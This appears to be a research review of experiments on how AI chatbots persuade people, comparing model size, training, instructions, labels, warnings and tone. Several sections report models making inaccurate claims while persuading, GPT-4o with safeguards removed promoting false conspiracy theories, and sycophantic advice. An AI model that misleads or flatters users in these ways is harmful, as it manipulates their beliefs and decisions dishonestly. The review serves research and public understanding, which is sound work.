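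*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 120 studies from four decades of research. People with stronger parasocial relationships tended to show more of the attitudes and behaviour that a message encouraged, and the correlation was strong. There was no significant link between these relationships and social deficiencies such as loneliness, which counts against the idea that only isolated people form them.

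A correlation of this kind can't show that the bond caused the persuasion. Parasocial relationships were also strongly correlated with seeing the media figure as similar to oneself. A viewer may follow a presenter because the two already agree about politics, which can make it look as if the presenter persuaded her.

Tukachinsky and colleagues found that parasocial interactions and lasting parasocial relationships were only moderately correlated, but they found no difference between the two in their effects on persuasion. If this holds for chatbots, a warm manner in the first conversation might achieve much of what a year of closeness does. But the comparison with television is imperfect, because a presenter gives every viewer the same performance, while a chatbot can draw on what a user has told it.

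### Friends and voting

Friendship between people raises the same problem of cause and effect, because people choose friends who resemble them, a tendency social scientists call homophily. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes a dispute about it. Christakis and Fowler had found that people were more likely to become obese if a friend, sibling or spouse had recently done so, and critics showed that observation alone can't separate influence from homophily. When Aral and colleagues studied how a social media app spread between friends, they attributed at least half of the adoptions to homophily.

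Since researchers can't randomly assign people's friends, some randomize what people hear about their friends instead. Bond and colleagues did this with 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). Almost all of the users saw a notice encouraging them to vote, with a button for telling others that they had voted and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. One small, randomly chosen group saw the notice without the faces, and another saw no notice.

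To check who had actually voted, the researchers matched users to public voting records using an anonymised method described in a separate paper, *Yahtzee*. Users who saw the notice with faces were 0.39% more likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The notice without faces had no detectable effect on turnout. Both notices had the same wording and link to polling places, so the difference in turnout came from showing users their friends.

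When a user received the version of the notice with faces, that user's close friends also became more likely to vote. Nearly all of the effect on friends was among close friends, whom the researchers identified by how often two people interacted on Facebook. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when voters were already hearing many other appeals to vote. Turnout again rose significantly, both among people who received the message and among their close friends.

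This experiment is better evidence for relationships than the parasocial studies, because it randomly assigned who received the notice and measured behaviour. Closeness was not randomly assigned, however, and close friends probably also talk more and live nearer to each other, so it is less clear what about them mattered. The effect on each person was tiny, and mattered only because the notice reached so many people.

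### From human sources to chatbots

Friends can put pressure on each other that a chatbot can't easily match. A user who sees that six friends have voted learns what people like her are doing, and she may expect one of them to ask whether she voted. A neighbour who recommends a candidate for mayor will also have to live under that mayor. A chatbot doesn't vote and loses nothing if its advice turns out badly, although the company behind it may lose a customer. A companion app could imitate some of this pressure by asking the next evening whether she voted, but that would work only if she minded disappointing it.

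The credibility experiments also differ from long-term chatbot use in that most of them gave people only a name or a short description of the source, followed by a single message. Hovland and Weiss used some real sources, so students already had opinions of Pravda and Oppenheimer, but those opinions were based on public reputation and rarely on personal experience. A year of using a chatbot could make someone trust it more firmly than any label would, or teach them exactly where it is unreliable.

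Closeness might not help much on factual questions either. Rieh notes in a review of how people judge information that someone can consider a friend honest and still doubt the friend's advice because the friend lacks expertise. The woman deciding whether to leave her job could feel the same about her old chatbot. She might listen to it about whether she is unhappy at work, which she has discussed with it for a year, but believe the stranger about how many employers are hiring.

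## Single-conversation experiments that vary the model

The credibility experiments kept a message the same and changed the name attached to it. In most experiments on AI persuasion, everyone instead talks to an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers vary the model behind it, its training or its instructions. If one version persuades people more than another, the difference must come from the conversation itself, including any credibility the chatbot gains as it talks.

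### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest set of these experiments in *Science* in December 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. They could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. All effects are given in points on this scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

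A 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points further. The table shows other changes that made the chatbots more persuasive. The starting effect is how far a chatbot moved people without each change.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
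| Reward model picks each reply, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Training on past conversations that persuaded people | 7.3 | 0.3 (may be chance) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to provide facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Among the open-source models that received identical post-training, a tenfold increase in training compute moved people's opinions by an additional 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which companies train with their own undisclosed methods, size made no detectable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 took an estimated five times as much compute to train and moved them by 10.5 points, while Grok 3 took an estimated twelve times as much and moved them by 9.1.

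Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods of training models to persuade. Training them to copy successful conversations had no measurable effect. Using a reward model to choose among draft replies made the open-source models about a third more persuasive on average. The 51% figure for post-training in the paper's abstract is the largest gain rather than a typical one. Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, and the researchers suggest that these models' draft replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter.

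The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a doorstep technique that relies on respectful listening and shared experience. Deep canvassing is about as close as a nine-minute chat comes to building a relationship, so its poor result is some evidence against rapport as a quick way to gain influence. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such techniques may work less well for an AI than for a person, for example if people think an AI is less able to empathise.

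Personalisation added less than a point however the researchers did it. In the simplest version, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others, they trained the model or the reward model on people's opinions and nine facts about them, such as age and party. These results are weak evidence about a chatbot that remembers months of conversation. The models without personalisation could still respond to everything their partner typed, so the experiments measured only the benefit of knowing a few things in advance. Filling in a survey also doesn't make people feel that a chatbot knows them.

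### General ability and trained persuasive skill

These results suggest that greater general ability makes models more persuasive, but the gains are slow. Extending the trend beyond the largest models of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a hundred times as much computing would add 3.2 points. Training aimed at persuasion takes much less computing. When the reward model chose its replies, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o took roughly fifty times as much computing to train.

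The GPT-4o update is harder to classify because outside researchers can't see what OpenAI changed. It may have made the model better at many things or mainly at holding people's interest. The two versions were thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing. Whatever the change was, it shows that a company can make a familiar assistant about a third more persuasive while keeping its name, its appearance and whatever trust its users already have.

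*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, in August 2025, chatbots argued either for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower local tuition fees at state colleges or against raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The researchers compared the share of people who took the chatbot's side with the share in a group that had seen nothing political. On tuition fees, the chatbots raised that share by 20 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by nearly 14 points and a campaign advertisement by about 6, though the advertisement figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

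Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues, winning over 22 people in every hundred on tuition fees and 16 on the minimum wage. xAI's Grok 4 won over 19 and 13. Across both experiments, Claude models came first and Grok came last. The differences between companies' models were smaller than the gap between a typical chatbot and the campaign videos.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. An earlier study in a similar setting gives this some support, because it used an older Claude model and found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The differences between companies fit the conclusion less well. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, about double the score of OpenAI's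 o3. A month later, Grok 4 was the weakest persuader of the four models. Newer models may well persuade better than older ones from the same company, but a model's test scores are a poor guide to whether it will persuade better than a competitor's model.

Instructions also worked differently from model to model. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to provide information that had done best in the *Science* experiments and found no overall benefit. It made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1 persuaded about 13% of people with it, compared with 17% without it.

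### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the most persuasive models were persuasive because they packed their replies with information. They used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

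Accuracy tended to fall. Overall, the fact-checking rated 81% of claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was already about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. The reward model also made open-source models slightly less accurate. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate but not more persuasive.

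The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a large open-source model to make information up. It made somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no detectable extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One plausible explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs short of good ones and adds inaccurate ones.

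Combining the best model, training, instructions and personalisation gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 text conversations. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policy questions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

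| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week to prepare, and typically about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research in total, plus coaching | 9.7 |
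| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the most persuasive stood to win £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. The researchers also estimated each person's persuasiveness in the first two experiments, and nobody exceeded the AI's average.

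For the second experiment, the researchers built a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

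The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words and replied in under a second. With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is stronger evidence for the importance of information than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed how much the AI could say. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the other party understood them and how enjoyable the chat was fell by only 6 or 7 points. But the restriction changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

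It is also unclear why making many claims is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the AI would seem more credible because of its output, much like the cigarette advertisement with twenty reasons.

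In the example of the woman deciding whether to leave her job, both chatbots can write far faster than a human adviser, so her mediocre old chatbot would share some of the advantage that the AI had over the debaters. The brilliant but unfamiliar chatbot's advantage over the old one is the difference between two models, which was usually a few points in these experiments.

### From opinions to actions

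In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour instead of opinions. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real UK petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation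 of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also offered participants other ways to help the organisation. After the persuasive conversation, they donated about 8p more of their bonus and were 11 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money, but that result depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

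The kinds of conversation that changed opinions more did not detectably produce more signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed detectably from zero, but both are very imprecise because the experiments compared so few combinations or strategies. The first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any pattern harder to detect.

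In both experiments, the versions from which people said they learned most also changed opinions most, but learning had no such link with signing petitions. Instructing the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the techniques increased it by 23.7.

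The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while most signatures came from people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference in politics between persuading people and mobilising them. This leaves more room for a relationship to matter, because getting a willing person to act may depend less on good arguments than on asking at the right moment, and a chatbot that someone opens every evening has many more chances to ask. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, so these experiments provide weaker evidence about decisions as serious as leaving a job.

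### Conspiracy theories and the value of truth

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. Each of 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, put the average reduction across nine trials of this kind at 0.45 SD, though their own experiment was of a quite different kind.

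These results could mean that AI persuades well when it argues for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* with 3,996 Americans, who each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The table shows how far people's belief moved in the direction the AI argued, on a 0 to 100 scale.

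| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet GPT-4o promoted them about as effectively as it debunked them unless the researchers told it to be accurate. With that instruction, it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and it was less convincing when it did argue for it. It still increased belief, because a model can mislead people by picking true facts and leaving out their context. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

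Debunking theories had some advantages over promoting them that the averages don't show. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation corrected the false arguments, people believed the theory less than they had before the first one. When participants drafted social media posts about their theory, debunking changed what they were willing to share far more than promotion did.

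Participants gave little sign of noticing when an AI misled them. With both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, they rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against it, and said they had learned more from them. With the version that had no safeguards, their trust in AI generally also rose more after it had promoted a theory than after it had argued against one. So an AI can gain trust in a single conversation by saying something false but interesting. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in their study of conversations about policy, where participants' belief that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

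### How long the effects last

Changes in political opinion faded faster than the drop in conspiracy belief. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with human experts, typically about ten months after their policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the charity experiment, those who had talked to the AI didn't donate detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

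The conspiracy results may have lasted longer because the AI addressed each person's own reasons for their belief. That would fit Petty and Cacioppo's claim that careful thought produces more lasting change. But the experiments also differed in topics, models and participants, so this is only one possible explanation.

An effect that shrinks from 13 points to 2 matters more if the conversation happens every week than if it happens once. A chatbot that people return to could renew the effect before it fades, which would give it an advantage over a more capable one that they use only once. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest repeated conversations for further research, because their experiments can't show whether the effects would build up or level off.

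### The trust people bring to a first conversation

These experiments show that an AI can change people's opinions, and sometimes their actions, without any relationship. They can't show how much a relationship would add, because none of the participants had one with the chatbot they were talking to. If a model can move a participant by 13 points, it might move a user of many years by 14 points or by 25, and the data give no reason to prefer either figure. It might even move that user less, if they have learned where it tends to go wrong.

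The experiments also don't remove trust altogether, because people arrive with opinions about AI and may assume that a researcher's chatbot is respectable. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out how much such assumptions matter. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they repeated the earlier debunking conversations and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time.

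Of these changes, only an instruction to persuade without facts or reasoning substantially weakened the AI's effect. The AI remained about as effective when the researchers told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate. It also remained effective when they told it to inform rather than persuade, cut its replies to about half their length, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's beliefs. When participants explained what had changed their minds, larger shifts in belief were more strongly associated with mentions of factual arguments than with signs of rapport.

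The result for shorter replies complicates the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. However, slowing the AI down in the contest with debaters cut its messages to about a fifth of their usual length, a much larger change than halving them. A few facts that address a person's own reasons may also persuade more than a long list that doesn't.

Knowing the AI's goal (persuasion knowledge) should have made people more sceptical, but it did little to protect them from being persuaded. This counts against the simplest trust explanation, that people accept what an AI says because they think it is neutral. They could still have believed it was competent and honest about the facts while knowing which side it was on.

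The AI did have a larger effect on people who generally trusted AI. Before the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed that they generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT. Combining three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the AI reduced conspiracy belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust, 14.1 among those with average trust and 17.4 among those with high trust. The reduction was substantial even in the low-trust group, but it was about 60% larger in the high-trust group.

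Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern in their research on promoting conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI more moved further both towards a theory and away from it, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. The researchers didn't assign people their level of trust in either case, so some of the difference may reflect other traits of trusting people, such as being easier to persuade in general.

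The contest with human experts is another check because participants weren't told whether they were talking to an AI, so an AI label can't have helped it win by making it seem more expert. Many may still have guessed, since a person can't write 300 words in under a second.

The effect of having many facts may depend on trust. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as much as accurate ones, which suggests that participants mostly trusted the claims rather than checking them. On the Bayesian account, a long list of unchecked facts would have persuaded them very little if they had suspected the chatbot of inventing all of it. The more capable models could probably use facts so effectively because most participants assumed they were truthful.

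One result suggests that this benefit of the doubt may shrink with experience. In the experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, the beliefs of people who used AI more often shifted less, by 4.2 points per standard deviation of use. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity always increases influence. But the researchers measured how often people used AI of any kind, and people who have learned to doubt chatbots in general may still believe one they talk to every day.

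## Single-conversation experiments that vary how the speaker is seen

Some researchers have applied Hovland and Weiss's design to AI. They use the same model, and sometimes the exact same text, but change who people think they are dealing with or how friendly the model sounds. If an AI's influence on strangers depends heavily on trust, these changes should make a large difference.

### Telling people that an AI wrote it

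Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote it and another that a human policy expert did. They didn't tell a third group who wrote it.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale, and the label made no detectable difference. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.1 points more than with no label. The true gap between the AI and human labels could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 points against the AI to 0.8 points in its favour. About nine in ten people in the labelled groups believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older participants were the one exception,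 moving about 3 points less for a supposed AI than for a supposed human.

Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views. Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis found that credibility matters most to people like that, so the study had a good chance of detecting an effect of credibility. But the labels may not have changed how credible the source seemed, because both described the author as an expert and participants judged the message about equally accurate whichever label they saw. The result suggests that a source described as an expert loses little persuasiveness when it is labeled an AI, but it doesn't show that credibility is unimportant.

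Labels have a larger effect on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on AI-made images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, while the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

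Earlier research on labelled text had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, and another in which people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what researchers measured, since people can say they prefer human authors and still change their minds by the same amount whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

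People might react more strongly to the idea of an AI in a conversation than when reading a text. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) with 955 people who held either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers introduced it either as an AI or as an "expert", and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like style.

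Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and other dubious beliefs fell by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between the AI and "expert" groups or between the two styles. The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments that clearly treated the speaker as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

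Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design and found a large difference. They recruited 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each person believed. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this more believable.

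Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one, and rose by less than a point in a control group that chatted about the fire department. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less judged by a machine. People who knew they were talking to an AI also found it less neutral and felt it threatened their freedom to decide.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of those given the human label, because they doubted that their human partner was real. The AI group had no equivalent exclusion, and people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If none of those 87 had changed their minds, including them would have cut the human label's lead from about 6 points to less than 2.

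Ballot and colleagues offer two other explanations for the conflict with Boissin's results. People care more about health than about most conspiracy theories, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots between the two experiments. If wariness is growing, the 2024 label results may already understate how much influence a speaker loses by being labeled an AI.

### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which the AI label had the opposite effect, making the speaker more persuasive. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They thought they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against their starting position. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

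In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that it couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they put less effort into defending their own view and became more open to the opposing view. This differs from trust because participants only needed to think that arguing with the AI was pointless, not that it was expert or honest.

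Ballot's participants, by contrast, reported about as much counterarguing against the supposed AI as against the supposed human, even though the supposed AI persuaded them less. The topic could explain the difference. Few people care much about when they exercise, while someone who believes that officials lied about a disease may argue with anybody who denies it. Ballot and colleagues also measured counterarguing differently, by asking people afterwards whether they had silently looked for flaws, which is not the same as typing an objection.

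If Tomaino is right, experience with a chatbot could weaken the effect. Someone who has often corrected her chatbot and seen it concede has good reason to think its position can change, so she may argue with it more than a new user would.

### Warnings about motives

An AI label leaves the speaker's motives open. Other experiments give people a specific reason to doubt them, and these find clearer effects.

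DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the three-round conversation, the researchers warned half the participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. Half of these warnings also discussed the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from the opposing party.

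| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger warning also made complete reversals rarer. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one. A fourth group read that AI models in general have biases, which companies try to correct. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this general message did. People seem to have objected more to ChatGPT being on the other political side, which is a concern about its goodwill rather than its ability, than to the possibility that it was wrong.

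The transcripts support Tomaino's point about arguing back. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of ignoring the AI or losing interest. Still, most of the persuasive effect remained, and ChatGPT's arguments shifted people's views considerably even after the researchers told them it favoured their opponents.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a nonpartisan warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5.

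Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48% across topics, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the average shift by about 2 points, compared with a shift of about 8 points without a warning, so the reduction could be closer to a quarter than a half. Telling people which side the AI would argue for did not detectably reduce the shift further.

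General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could have been chance. People apparently applied the warning to that conversation without thinking much worse of AI in general. This complicates studies that ask people how much they trust AI in general, because their answer can stay the same while their willingness to believe a particular speaker on a particular subject changes.

These results seem to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues found that an AI debunked conspiracy theories about as well after announcing that it would try to change people's minds. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently when the dispute is about facts. The wording of the warning may matter too. Knowing that a speaker wants to persuade you gives you no particular reason to doubt its statistics, unless you also know that it picks them to suit one side. You would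 then have reason to doubt them even if they were all true, because on the Bayesian account such a speaker would have found support for its claim whatever the facts were.

The effects are large compared with the differences between models. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the weakest of four companies' models persuaded 14% fewer people than the strongest on one issue and 19% fewer on the other. A paragraph about ChatGPT's political bias reduced its influence by 23% or 28%. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that suspicion can reduce a good model's influence as much as switching to a competitor's weaker model would.

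### Closeness between strangers

Labels can also affect how close people feel to a speaker. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied this with 492 students in Germany. They used a 15-minute exercise that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly, in which two people take turns answering the same questions. Some participants got small-talk questions and others got personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was.

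The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, an older Google model, playing the roles of six fictional students. The researchers had collected all the answers beforehand, so neither kind of partner could react to what a participant wrote. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

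When all participants believed their partner was human, the AI's answers to the personal questions made them feel closer to their partner than the real students' answers did (average closeness 4.5 versus 3.9), but small talk showed no clear difference. The AI's answers used more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. The real students may have been more guarded because confiding in a stranger was risky for them.

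Among participants who answered personal questions, those who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it (3.7 on average) than those who thought it was human (4.2), and they wrote about 8% less. But even in the group that believed it was an AI, closeness grew by about one step on the scale during the exchange.

The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which the data don't fully support. That claim requires the AI's advantage over real students to be reliably larger with a human label than with an AI label, and the test for that difference was not significant. The data are better evidence that an AI label reduces closeness whether the partner is an AI or a human.

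The researchers also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could give real money to their partner. Almost half gave the maximum, which left too little variation to test whether people who felt closer to their partner trusted them more. Giving that much to someone they had met 15 minutes earlier suggests that students come to a university experiment already trusting strangers a good deal. The study also did not include any attempt to change participants' minds.

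### Tone, flattery and advice

It is far easier for a company to change how its chatbot sounds than to give it a history with each user. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Liao and Sundar tested one such change with 477 people. Participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. They sent it one question and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

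People found the conversational version more credible, even when the answer was absurd. Some participants had a button for checking the answer, and nearly half of them clicked it. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and a small warning icon alone did not lower it. Since participants mostly chose whether to click, those who did may already have been more doubtful.

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) measured more directly whether people would act on an AI's advice, which credibility ratings don't show. They gave 462 working adults six questions that involved comparing populations. After each answer, an AI recommended the option the participant hadn't chosen. One group received only the recommendation. For the other, the AI also acknowledged the participant's perspective, called their first answer understandable and fitted its wording to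 that answer.

The understanding version got more people to switch answers. It raised the odds of following the AI by about 51% when a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and by 80% when the AI was right, but the difference between those increases could have been due to chance. Sounding understanding made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, without clearly helping them tell the two apart. Mizrak and colleagues changed several things at once, including warmth, affirmation and the amount of text, so it is unclear which mattered.

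Flattery is harder to separate from content than a friendly tone is. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, more readily telling users what they wanted to hear. In follow-up experiments, such advice affected how people felt about their relationships. A friendly tone can leave a recommendation unchanged, as it did in Mizrak's experiment. But an adviser that flatters someone about a quarrel with her sister will probably also tell her that she was right, so any effect could come from the praise or from being told she was right.

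People will also act on personal advice without a long history with the adviser. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which Luettgau and colleagues had participants talk to an AI for 20 minutes. Participants later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Following such advice is risky, so they seem to have trusted the AI after a single conversation. The woman thinking of leaving her job might therefore act on a stranger's advice after one evening.

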